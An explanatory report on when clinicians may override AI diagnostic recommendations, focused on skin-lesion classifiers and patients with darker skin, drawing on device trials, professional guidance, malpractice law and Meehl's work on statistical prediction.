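# When clinicians may override an AI diagnostic recommendation, with the case of skin-lesion tools and darker skin

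## What an AI diagnostic recommendation is and what it means to override one

An AI diagnostic tool is software that takes data about a patient, such as a photograph, a scan or a sensor reading, and returns a statement about disease, often with a suggestion about what to do next. Developers build these tools by machine learning. They let a program adjust itself on thousands of past cases until its answers largely match the recorded diagnoses, rather than writing rules for recognising a disease themselves. A clinician overrides the tool when they see its output and decide to act differently from what it recommends.

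Tools for skin lesions (moles, patches and growths) are a useful test case. They aim to detect common skin cancers, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a pathologist to examine, can usually show whether the doctor or the tool was right. Developers have trained most of these tools on light skin, so a doctor with a dark-skinned patient has an obvious reason to doubt them.

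### From a picture to a score

Most skin tools work on a dermoscopic image, a close-up photograph that a clinician takes through a lighted magnifying lens. A convolutional neural network, a program made of successive layers of small filters, processes the image. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, later layers detect combinations of these, and the last layer produces a number for each possible label. During training, the program compares its output with the recorded diagnosis and adjusts its filters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) write in *CAMEO* that developers usually take a network already trained on a large general collection of images and retrain it on skin lesions. The most widely used public set of lesion images contains 10,015 images, mostly of light skin, from a clinic in Austria and a practice in Australia.

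The network learns on its own which features of the picture to use, and some of them have nothing to do with disease. Clinicians lay a small ruler beside the lesions that worry them, so a network can learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Attia and Mukherjee name two more false cues, the colour of the healthy skin around the lesion and the dark corners that a particular lens leaves on the image. They also cite an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, who trained a classifier on images with the lesion erased and found that it still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

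The recorded diagnoses also contain errors. Pearlman (2025), in *Traceability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2017 study that found only 82% concordance in pathologists' assessments of atypia in pigmented lesions. He contrasts a lesion tool with a vitamin D blood test, which measures the amount of a substance in a sample and which laboratories can check against shared reference materials. A lesion tool makes predictions based on resemblance to past cases, so the quality of those cases limits its accuracy.

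Some tools do not use images. In January 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a handheld device called DermaSensor for physicians who are not dermatologists. Its fibre-optic tip sends white light into the lesion and collects the light that scatters back. Boston University's *Innocent Mole or Skin Cancer?* explains that how the scattering changes with wavelength depends on the size and density of microscopic structures in the tissue. The device takes five recordings of each lesion, according to The Hospitalist (2024), and a classifier analyses them. The FDA's review, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024), lists two possible results, "Monitor" and "Investigate Further". The second comes with a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles that of malignant lesions.

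### Thresholds

A score becomes a recommendation when someone chooses a cut-off. One of the older systems in *Computer-Aided Decision Support for Melanoma Detection* gave each lesion a score between −5 and 5 and let users adjust the cut-off. Newer tools often don't show the score. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* describes Dermalyser, a prototype for primary care that returns either "Melanoma cannot be excluded" or "No signs of Melanoma".

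Two measures describe how well a cut-off works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. For any one model, moving the cut-off to raise one lowers the other. *MDSkin-Net* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 52.1% and a specificity of 94.8% at a cut-off of 0.5. Among 1,000 lesions, of which 195 are malignant as in the proportion in its test set, the model would catch about 102 cancers, miss 93 and raise 42 false alarms. Based on the precision the paper gives, lowering the cut-off to catch about 70% of cancers would find about 35 more of them but raise roughly 70 more false alarms.

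The value 0.5 has no fixed clinical meaning. At the same setting, the model in *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning of ResNet50 for High-Sensitivity Melanoma Detection on Dermoscopic Images* (2026) reached a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 89.1% on different data. The meta-analysis *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?* reports a pooled sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.82, but a doctor can learn little from these averages about the particular tool in her clinic.

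DermaSensor's makers set its cut-off for flagging a lesion very low. In the main trial, primary care physicians enrolled 1,579 lesions they found suspicious, and every lesion was biopsied. The device had a sensitivity of 95.5%, compared with 83.0% for the physicians, and a specificity of 20.7%, compared with their 54.2%. It flagged 214 of the 224 high-risk lesions, but also 1,074 of the 1,355 low-risk ones. The FDA accepted this trade-off because it judged a missed cancer, especially melanoma, to be much worse than a false alarm. Makers can lower specificity only so far. An earlier device with a specificity of 10% led to unnecessary biopsies and went out of production, according to Dermatology Times' *AI enabled devices equip PCPs to provide specialty care*.

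A reassuring result therefore means that the lesion scored below a threshold, and some cancers also score below it. DermaSensor puts the chance of malignancy after a "Monitor" result at 3.4% in the trial (10 of 291 lesions). Negative results were also inconsistent. When physicians scanned the same lesions twice, the two scans agreed 94.8% of the time on positive results but only 46.0% of the time on negative ones, though agreement on the high-risk lesions was 97.1%.

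Doctors generally cannot change the threshold a diagnostic tool uses. Developers set it and regulators oversee it. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), which covers skin tools for physicians trained in skin cancer, requires a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions with high potential to spread, unless the maker can justify less. It also lists a changed threshold among the changes that can require a new regulatory review. Thresholds still differ between places and versions. DERM, an image tool that the company Skin Analytics supplies to Britain's National Health Service (NHS), used thresholds for hospital clinics in the trial behind *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, while live services use other ones. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health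 technology* reports a specificity of 41 to 49% for one version of DERM and 70 to 73% for another, with both catching at least 96% of cancers. A "low risk" label therefore reflects somebody's earlier judgment about how many missed cancers are tolerable for how many spared biopsies, and that judgment can differ between tools or between versions of the same tool.

### Who acts on the output

In the simplest arrangement, the AI's output is advice and the clinician decides. Regulators call such a tool adjunctive. DermaSensor is authorised on these terms. The physician must already find the lesion suspicious, must weigh the result with everything else from the examination, and must not treat it as a replacement for biopsy. The FDA classes reliance on the output alone as misuse. Clinicians use the advice at different points in their decisions. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General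 Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. Some described AI as a guide to consult before deciding, some as one tool among many, some as a check on a decision already made, and some as a second opinion when they could not decide. Several stressed that the image leaves out information such as how long the lesion has been there, whether it itches and what the patient's other moles look like.

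In other settings, the software sorts patients before any clinician has looked at them. *MDSkin-Net* proposes using its model this way, as a first pass over large numbers of images, followed by expert review. The clinician still sees the patient or the image eventually, but the sorting has already affected how soon and how closely they look.

A service can also let the software discharge patients. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, conditionally approved DERM for three years in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Staff photograph the lesion and the software assigns a suspected diagnosis. A dermatologist reviews any lesion it labels cancer or pre-cancer. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway with a written result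 and advice to come back if the lesion changes. NHS England estimates in *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases this way.

In this report, "override" applies where the tool advises and a clinician decides. Where software discharges a patient alone, no clinician is in a position to disagree. The same product can be used in either way, depending partly on the patient's skin colour. NICE and NHS England both ask for a "second read" by a health professional when the patient has black or brown skin, and NICE left that recommendation unchanged when it reviewed the guidance in March 2026. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, a page by the developer Skin Analytics, describes sending patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. The clinician can then refuse the discharge. NICE records that second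 readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40 to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. Since DERM missed very few cancers at those trusts, most of the reversals probably kept patients with harmless lesions in the queue.

### Two directions of override

A clinician can override a diagnostic tool by acting on a lesion it cleared, for instance by taking a biopsy, or by leaving alone a lesion it flagged. If she is wrong, the first decision puts the patient through an unnecessary procedure, while the second lets a cancer keep growing.

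Dismissing a warning and acting against reassurance also differ in how often the doctor will turn out to be right, which depends on the tool's cut-off. In DermaSensor's trial, five out of six flagged lesions were low-risk, so a physician who dismissed a warning at random would usually have been right but would occasionally have missed a high-risk lesion, with potentially disastrous results. A physician who did a biopsy after a "Monitor" result would have found a high-risk lesion about once in 29 times. These frequencies alone don't show which override is safer, because missing a high-risk lesion can do far more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. A reason that justifies an extra biopsy may therefore be much too weak to justify ignoring a warning.

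### The standard of care

Doctors answer for these decisions under the general legal standard of care, which is the care that a reasonably competent clinician would give in the same circumstances. A doctor who falls below it is negligent if harm follows. The test concerns what the doctor did with what was knowable at the time, so neither a cancer found later nor a benign biopsy proves negligence. An AI result is now one of the circumstances, but how much weight a competent doctor would give it is unsettled. Pearlman imagines a melanoma without pigment that a tool classes as benign, so that no referral follows, and asks whether the clinician, the device company or the makers of the underlying model should be responsible. He expects future court cases to decide. NICE tells professionals to take its guidance fully into account, but says it does not override their individual responsibility for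 decisions about each patient.

### The Fitzpatrick scale

Studies that report a tool's accuracy by skin colour mostly use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types. In the version that the FDA's review of DermaSensor uses, type I always burns and never tans, type IV burns minimally and tans well, and type VI never burns. Attia and Mukherjee add colour to the description, from very light skin at type I to deeply pigmented brown or black skin at type VI. But how skin reacts to sunlight is a poor guide to its colour. DermaSensor's trial enrolled 1,005 people, of whom 976 were White and seven were Black, yet it counted 128 as type V or VI. Only 29 participants were not White, so at least 99 of the 128 must have been White people who tan easily or do not burn. Clinical experts told NICE that future studies should instead use spectrophotometry, which measures the melanin in the skin more accurately.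 Until they do, an accuracy figure for types V and VI may come from patients quite unlike the one a clinician is seeing.

### The running case

In a hypothetical case, a patient with type VI skin shows a family physician a changing dark patch on the sole of the foot. The physician photographs it through a dermoscope and runs an AI tool on the image, which returns "low risk". The tool is advisory, so the physician makes the decision, and she still wants a biopsy.

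The case does not specify which tool she is using, what its label covers or how it performs on very dark skin, all of which matter a good deal. The lesion's site matters too. DermaSensor's label excludes palms and soles, and NICE regards AI assessment as unsuitable for lesions there. Yet people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely than others to have lesions in these places, where NICE notes that lesions carry a higher risk of cancer.

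If the physician follows the tool and the patch is a melanoma, it can grow and spread before it is treated. Patients with black or brown skin already tend to be diagnosed later and to do worse. If she takes the biopsy and the patch is harmless, the patient has had an unnecessary wound on the sole of the foot, some anxious days and perhaps a scar. One needless biopsy is a small harm, but doctors who distrust every reassuring result would do many of them, and according to NICE, 94% of urgent skin referrals already turn out not to be cancer. She could also send the patient to a dermatologist and leave the biopsy to someone with more experience, but the patient would have to wait.

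What would justify this physician in going ahead with the biopsy despite the tool's result? Is doubt about the tool's accuracy on skin like this patient's enough by itself?

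## The view that the physician's own judgment decides

Medical professional bodies commonly hold that the physician who wants to biopsy the patch on the sole may do so whatever the tool recommends. On this view the tool is an instrument, and the physician decides what to do with its reading because she holds the licence and owes the duty to the patient. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, likewise describes surgeons in current practice as owning the decisions they make while delivering care.

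The physician is free to override the tool, but she needs her own reason whether she follows it or not. If she leaves the patch alone and it turns out to be a melanoma, she cannot defend that choice by citing the tool's "low risk" rating alone. She also cannot justify a biopsy by saying that she distrusts computers.

### What the state medical boards' federation expects

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the American boards that license and discipline doctors. Its House of Delegates, with members from all 70 boards, adopted a report on AI in April 2024 (FSMB, 2024). The accountability section of that report, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), develops this view in some detail. The report holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and recommends closer scrutiny as a tool's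 function comes closer to the practice of medicine. It concentrates on physicians because the boards have no power over software. The report is guidance to the boards and has no legal force of its own.

Before any disagreement with the tool arises, FSMB expects the physician to know about its design, training data and outputs, so that she can assess its reliability and recognise bias. Once she chooses to use it, she must respond appropriately to what it recommends. She cannot ignore a result she disagrees with, because the record must show how she used it or will use it.

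A physician who follows the recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) warns that a physician who implements the tool's advice without one may fall outside the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A medical board could therefore in principle question a decision that harmed nobody, whereas a malpractice claim requires an injury.

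A physician who departs from the recommendation should document her rationale and be prepared to defend it if the patient is harmed. If she follows the recommendation, she must record how she used the tool and have a reason ready, but she need not write that reason down. FSMB does not explain the difference, and a busy doctor could take it as an incentive to agree. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

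FSMB says that a physician's reason for disagreeing with an AI recommendation should generally be that following it "would not uphold the standard of care". The physician in the running case probably has such a reason. If a reasonably competent family physician would biopsy or refer a changing dark patch on the sole whatever a photograph classifier returned, then leaving it alone would fall below the standard. She does not have to prove anything about the tool's accuracy on dark skin.

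Suppose instead that the lesion is a small, stable mole on the forearm, and that her only doubt comes from the tool's training on mostly light skin. She would have to argue that a competent physician would not rely on this tool for this patient. FSMB asks physicians to make reasonable efforts to identify and address bias before they use AI, and it wants developers to disclose the racial and ethnic make-up of their training data. But it doesn't say whether the lack of any accuracy figure for dark skin would be enough to support her argument, how large a measured accuracy gap would have to be, or whether a lesion outside the tool's intended use would automatically count.

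The test also works poorly when competent doctors would make different choices. Some might biopsy the forearm mole, and others might photograph it and look again in three months. Following the tool and doing the biopsy would then both uphold the standard of care. Read strictly, FSMB's test gives the physician no acceptable reason for the biopsy, even if the patient badly wants one. The word "generally" presumably leaves room for such cases, but FSMB gives no examples.

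FSMB does not want boards to forbid tools whose calculations are too complex for anyone to follow. It accepts that a physician may be unable to explain step by step how such a tool reached its recommendation. But it still expects her to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool did so, and to explain why following or ignoring the recommendation met the standard of care.

Interpreting how a skin-lesion classifier reached its result is a lot to ask of a physician. A physician looking at "low risk" cannot tell whether the network responded to the lesion or to a false cue such as a ruler, so her interpretation would often be a guess. But she can explain why her decision met the standard of care, using the history, the examination and whatever is known about the tool's accuracy in similar patients. That explanation seems more useful than an interpretation of the tool, and a board could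 reasonably give it more weight.

### What other professional bodies add

Four more recent statements also describe AI as support for the physician's judgment, and say that physicians should keep using that judgment when they have an AI result. They differ in what they say about overriding the result.

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) takes the firmest position on the physician's authority. Its "physician in the loop" principle requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and to keep final authority over them, before they influence a patient's care. Taken literally, this would rule out the British arrangement in which DERM discharges some patients without a clinician's review. However, the statement also accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks under human accountability,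 and it does not explain how this fits with the review requirement.

The World Medical Association asks for mechanisms that let clinicians and patients question, review or override AI recommendations "when appropriate", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It also asks health services to track how AI recommendations relate to final clinical decisions, which would let a hospital see how often its doctors override a tool. It opposes using data about clinicians to penalise them. A doctor who expected punishment for a high override rate might start agreeing with the tool to protect herself.

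The American College of Physicians (ACP), whose members are mostly internal medicine specialists, published an ethics paper on AI at the start of September 2026. The ACP's *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) presents preserving physician judgment as one of the paper's aims. As RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) words it, AI should promote, not replace, independent clinical judgment based on the patient's individual needs and values.

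According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the ACP considers the loss of clinical skill through reliance on AI an ethical problem, because patients suffer when a system errs and the physician can no longer catch the mistake. The authority to override a tool does little for patients if the physician can no longer tell when to do so.

The ACP also rejects blanket distrust. As epocrates summarises it, physicians should neither assume that all models are biased nor withhold AI from particular groups of patients. Withholding it can create a feedback loop in which the tool performs worse for the patients left out. Physicians should instead be ready to explain whether a system applies to the patient in front of them, much as they already do with clinical trial findings. The physician in the running case therefore needs to know something about this particular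 tool, because the patient's dark skin and the use of AI are too general a reason to distrust it.

Guidance from the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta, which regulates doctors in that Canadian province, comes closest to this report's case. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025, updated March 2026) asks doctors to be especially cautious with patients whom the training data may underrepresent, and to consider whether those data are representative and reliable enough for the person they are assessing. The college's example is dermatology, where some tools perform poorly on darker skin and lead to missed or inaccurate diagnoses. The college also asks doctors to record how and when they used AI, particularly when it informed a diagnosis.

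CPSA also warns that failing to use a helpful tool can harm patients, and compares this with refusing to use a defibrillator on someone in cardiac arrest. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of current diagnostic AI, but the point is fair. A physician is as responsible for the consequences of ignoring a good tool as for those of trusting a bad one. The document is advice, not a standard of practice, so departing from it does not by itself break a rule.

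The Royal Australasian College of Physicians' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025) is a draft position statement with its sign-off dates still blank. It says that AI should "augment but not usurp" physicians' reasoning, and that physicians should have a right to opt out of using it. It differs from FSMB mainly on liability. Under the draft, clinicians, employers, developers and vendors would share liability, but a clinician who did not know, and had no reason to know, of a tool's quality or safety problems would not be liable. The World Medical Association also wants shared and proportional liability, but leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician.

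That exemption might not help a physician who accepted a "low risk" result for a patient with type VI skin. CPSA's own guidance mentions that some dermatology tools are weaker on darker skin, so she would find it hard to claim that she had no reason to suspect this. But the warning is general, and she can learn little from it about the product in her clinic. If the developer has published no separate figures for dark skin, she may have good reason to suspect a problem and no way to check.

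None of the four bodies lists the conditions under which a physician may override a diagnostic tool. The ACP's paper counts some 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide, RheumNow reports. There is much less practical advice for the individual consultation.

### State law

Some American states have turned parts of this view into law. In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?*, Shryock (2026) interviewed Dan Silverboard, a health care lawyer at Holland & Knight, who said that several states, through statutes or their medical boards, have made the medical professional ultimately responsible for approving or rejecting AI recommendations. He cited a Texas statute that requires providers who use AI to record patient encounters to verify that the record is accurate. He also mentioned North Carolina in connection with state legislation and board guidance on documenting AI use.

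Silverboard's own advice is a little stricter than FSMB's. He thinks physicians should note whether they used AI, whether they followed it, and why, even when they agree with the tool. He gave no example of a statute that says when a clinician may reject a diagnosis. On his account, the law in these states identifies who is responsible for the decision, and the quality of the reason is judged by the ordinary standard of care.

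Developers have an interest in this arrangement. According to Silverboard, many vendor contracts require a physician to sign off on the output and broadly disclaim the vendor's liability. He thinks vendors could still be liable for a wholly deficient product, such as one trained on biased or false data. A physician can therefore be held responsible for a tool whose threshold she did not choose and whose training data she has never seen.

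### Why ordinary care is the safe course

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019), the best-known legal analysis of this problem, describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommendation may match standard care or depart from it, it may be right or wrong for this patient, and the physician may follow or reject it, which makes eight combinations. For simplicity, the example assumes only two possible doses, so a physician who rejects the recommended dose gives the other one.

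| The AI recommends | For this patient, the advice is | The physician | Outcome | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows it | Good | None |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Injury | Liable |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Injury | None |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Good | None |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Follows it | Good | None |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Rejects it | Injury | None |
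| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows it | Injury | Liable |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Good | None |

The physician is liable in only two of the eight combinations. In both, she gave nonstandard care and the patient was harmed, but she ignored the AI in one and followed it in the other. The AI's advice doesn't affect her liability. A physician who gives standard care is not liable, even when the AI correctly recommended something else and the patient was harmed because she didn't follow the recommendation.

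This view follows from malpractice law, which has traditionally required a physician to use the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally possess. Expert witnesses tell the court what that is. As long as most physicians do not base their decisions on an AI tool, its output does not change what counts as ordinary care. A physician's legally safest course is therefore to do what she would have done without the tool and to treat its advice as confirmation at most. Radiology Business quotes Price and colleagues' complaint that current law "incentivizes physicians to minimize the potential value of AI", sometimes to patients' detriment.

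The grid supports a biopsy for the patch on the sole. If ordinary care for a changing dark patch there is a biopsy or a referral, then a "low risk" result is in effect advice to give nonstandard care. A physician who rejects it is safe in law if the patch is benign, and she avoids the worse position of following the tool and missing a melanoma. A physician who dismisses a warning has much less legal protection. If ordinary care is to biopsy a suspicious lesion and the tool also flags it, leaving it alone leads to liability when the patient comes to harm.

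The law only partly supports the view that the physician's own judgment decides. It protects her judgment when she agrees with what competent colleagues do. American courts commonly accept more than one course of action if a respectable minority of physicians follows each, so she has some room to disagree with other physicians. But the law would not protect her if she acted on a private theory that dark patches on the sole can safely wait.

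The argument depends on custom, which Price and colleagues expected to change. In a passage quoted by HealthExec, they predicted that physicians would be able to defend nonstandard care by citing an AI recommendation well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting one. If they are right, physicians who override a tool in favour of ordinary care will keep their legal protection until well after courts begin to accept that defence.

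Seven years later, the main premise still seems to hold. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the use of medical AI as not yet customary and the failure to use it as not yet negligent. But the review also cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Those claims fall under English negligence law, which has its own test, and the article does not show how any of them will end.

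Custom also matters less in some places than the grid assumes. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, note that some jurisdictions have replaced customary practice with the standard of a "reasonable physician". A court applying this standard could ask whether it was sensible to ignore a well-tested tool, even if most doctors would have ignored it. When Tobia and colleagues tested versions of the grid on mock jurors, they judged physicians who followed AI more favourably than the grid predicts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a cross-national randomised trial, has since examined the same question.

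Two of the three original authors, Price and Cohen, have since shifted their attention from the individual doctor to hospitals. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024), they argue that existing doctrines work poorly for medical AI, partly because a system's performance can vary substantially from one place to another. They would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, provided that hospitals can get the information they need. The third author, Sara Gerke, was a subject-matter expert on the committee behind FSMB's report, which takes a different approach. A board that adopted the report could ask a physician for her reasons in any of the eight combinations, including the six in which the grid shows no liability.

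### Is "my judgment" enough of a reason?

The best argument for this view is that the physician has information that the tool lacks, such as the lesion's history and the look of the patient's other moles. She can also ask what the patient wants. One patient may gladly accept a scar to be rid of the worry, while another may be reluctant to have surgery on a foot he depends on for work. Dermatology Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports a related argument from the ACP's paper, that AI cannot be accountable to patients or come to appreciate their individual values over time.

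But knowing more about the patient does not guarantee a better diagnosis. The primary care physicians in DermaSensor's main trial examined their patients in person and still missed about one in six high-risk lesions.

A physician may override the tool because she knows the patch has changed, which is evidence the tool did not have. She may also override it because she reads the same image differently, but her licence does not make her reading more accurate than the tool's. The professional statements describe both as clinical judgment, though the added evidence is the stronger reason to override.

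The main difficulty with this view is that a physician can defend any override by citing her own judgment. A doctor who noticed a change in the lesion can do so, and so can one who dismissed a warning because the clinic was running late. If judgment alone is enough, no override is wrong until the patient comes to harm, and even then the doctor can say that she used her judgment.

Holders of the view reply that judgment has never meant this in medicine. FSMB requires the physician to document her reason for departing from the tool, and the reason should generally be that following the advice would have fallen below the standard of care. She can't just write "I disagreed", but she can write that the patch had doubled in size and that competent physicians biopsy such patches. Another physician can check that statement against the history and normal practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports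 a similar requirement for following the tool, which is that clinicians should be able to justify accepting advice by more than the fact that a system produced it.

The reply works well against laziness and whim, but it is weaker where the profession has no settled practice. The standard of care depends on what competent physicians do, and if few of them use a skin tool routinely, there is little agreement about when to disregard one. Two doctors could see the same stable forearm mole on the same dark-skinned patient and write opposite notes, and a medical board might well accept both. One would say that the tool is unproven on such skin, and the other that it is authorised and nothing else looked suspicious.

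A single note also cannot show whether a doctor's overrides help patients, because each override may look reasonable even if most of them are wrong. The tracking that the World Medical Association recommends could reveal this if a hospital compared overrides with later biopsy results and also followed up the lesions that doctors did not biopsy. Without such a comparison, a board or court will mostly see the few overrides that led to a complaint.

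The physician in the running case can meet these constraints because the patch is changing and is on the sole, and both reasons would also apply to a patient with very light skin. A physician whose only reason is the patient's skin colour is in a harder position. CPSA would want her to be cautious and the ACP would want her not to assume bias, and she can do both only if she knows how this tool performs on skin like her patient's.

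## The view that a validated tool should be followed unless there is a specific reason not to

The second view is that doctors should follow a validated tool by default and depart from it only for a specific reason. If researchers have tested a tool on new patients and found it more accurate than doctors, a doctor who often replaces its answers with her own will probably make more mistakes than the tool would have made alone. The main evidence for this view is much older than medical AI.

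### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and forms an overall impression. In statistical prediction, somebody enters the information into a formula or table built from past cases and accepts the result. Some of the formulas were crude, such as one for parole that just counted how many of 21 factors pointed towards success or failure.

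Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, that compared clinicians' judgment with a formula. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better, as Pollock records in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In a study by Sarbin, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota from their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, did no better than the clerk, although they had the same two numbers as well as further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student.

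This is a problem for defending the physician's judgment on the ground that she has information the tool lacks. The counsellors also had extra information, and it did not help. The reason may be that people are good at noticing relevant facts but much worse at combining them. In another of Meehl's studies, skilled readers of case files rated specific factors in each case well enough for a rough formula to predict the outcome from their ratings. When the same readers predicted the outcome directly, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another.

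Melton's study most closely resembles an override. In it, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a formula, and the other three were more accurate by margins that could have been chance. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the formula alone, although this result was borderline significant. Counsellors who were weak predictors did as well as the good ones when they used the statistical table.

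The pattern has held up. In a 1996 preface, Meehl cited Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis of 136 studies, no more than 5% of which found the clinician's informal method more accurate than the formula. Some of the rest found the two methods roughly equal in accuracy. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout propose a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, a statistical rule is at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more reliable. They limit this claim to social prediction, such as forecasts of how people will behave.

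Meehl also argued, in a 1986 paper, that it is not sound ethical practice to forecast something important about a person by an inefficient method that costs that person or the taxpayer ten times as much, even if the method feels warmer to the psychologist. In medicine, this means that diagnosing a patient in person does not show more respect if the diagnosis is worse.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to skin-lesion tools. Nearly all the studies in Meehl's book were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis, which are not much like reading a photograph of a mole. He also warned that he knew too little about the skill of the clinicians involved, and that some researchers had tuned a formula on the same people whose outcomes it then predicted, which makes a formula look better than it is. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity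 of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) cites more direct evidence, a 2019 comparison in which a neural network outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists at classifying dermoscopic images of melanoma. But the task left out the patient's history and the examination, which dermatologists would normally use, so the comparison favored the network.

A tool can also be validated without being better than physicians. DermaSensor had higher sensitivity than the physicians in its main trial but not higher specificity, so accuracy figures alone cannot show which was better.

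### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for exceptions. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday night, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, even though the formula has an excellent record and nobody has tested how broken legs affect cinema visits.

The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it almost settles the question and anyone can check it. The formula leaves it out only because broken legs are too rare in the past data to be included. A feeling that the professor is tired has none of these advantages.

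A doctor can find specific reasons to override a tool too often. Suppose a tool gives the right answer for 850 of 1,000 patients. A doctor doubts 60 of its 150 wrong answers and 140 of its 850 right ones, and she reverses all 200. Her doubts are informative, because the tool is wrong in 30% of the cases she doubts and in only 15% of cases overall. But she corrects 60 errors and creates 140, so the number of right answers falls from 850 to 770.

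When there are only two possible answers, an override improves accuracy only if the tool is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. The odds that this tool is right start at 85 to 15, so to reverse them the physician needs a reason that occurs nearly six times as often when the tool is wrong as when it is right. Her doubts arose only about two and a half times as often. If she had overridden the tool 20 times, each time for a reason nearly as decisive as a broken leg, and had been right 18 times, the number of correct diagnoses would have risen from 850 to 866.

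She may never notice that her overrides do harm, because she is likely to remember the 60 successes. If she wrongly dismisses a warning and does not take a biopsy, it may be years before anyone discovers the mistake, perhaps at another clinic. Experiments have since directly tested how well clinicians choose which AI recommendations to override.

The example treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for skin cancer. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a high-risk lesion is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worth doing once the chance of a high-risk lesion passes 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. In DermaSensor's trial, the chance after a "Monitor" result was 3.4%, so a reason that raised the odds by about 40% would justify a biopsy. The chance among flagged lesions was about 17%, so a reason would have to cut the odds by about three-quarters to justify dismissing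 a warning.

The statistical argument therefore weighs much more heavily against ignoring warnings than against taking extra biopsies. The physician in the running case needs a fact that makes melanoma noticeably more likely than the tool's result alone suggests, even if that fact is not decisive. A recent change in the patch may be enough.

Meehl's contemporaries had a more basic objection, that a figure for a group does not describe any one member of it. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, denied that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents reoffend. Taken literally, this objection would rule out using group figures in any individual's decision. But a patient choosing between an operation that kills one person in ten and one that kills one in a hundred should care about the difference, even though he will have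 only one operation.

But a more defensible version of Allport's objection is that every patient belongs to many groups, and the tool's accuracy may differ between them. An accuracy figure for all patients and one for patients with type VI skin can both be correct and still support different decisions. The doctor has to decide which figure to use, and often only the one for all patients exists.

### Bolam and Bolitho

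English courts mainly use the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) to decide when a doctor may reasonably do what other doctors would not. A doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. In *Bolam*, staff had given a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints, and the convulsions injured him badly. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the hospital was found not negligent.

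*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited how far doctors can rely on common practice as a defence. A child had died after doctors did not put a tube into his airway to help him breathe. The House of Lords found no negligence, but it held that the medical opinion behind a decision must have a logical basis, and that experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits. If their view fails that test, a court can find the doctor negligent even though many colleagues would have done the same.

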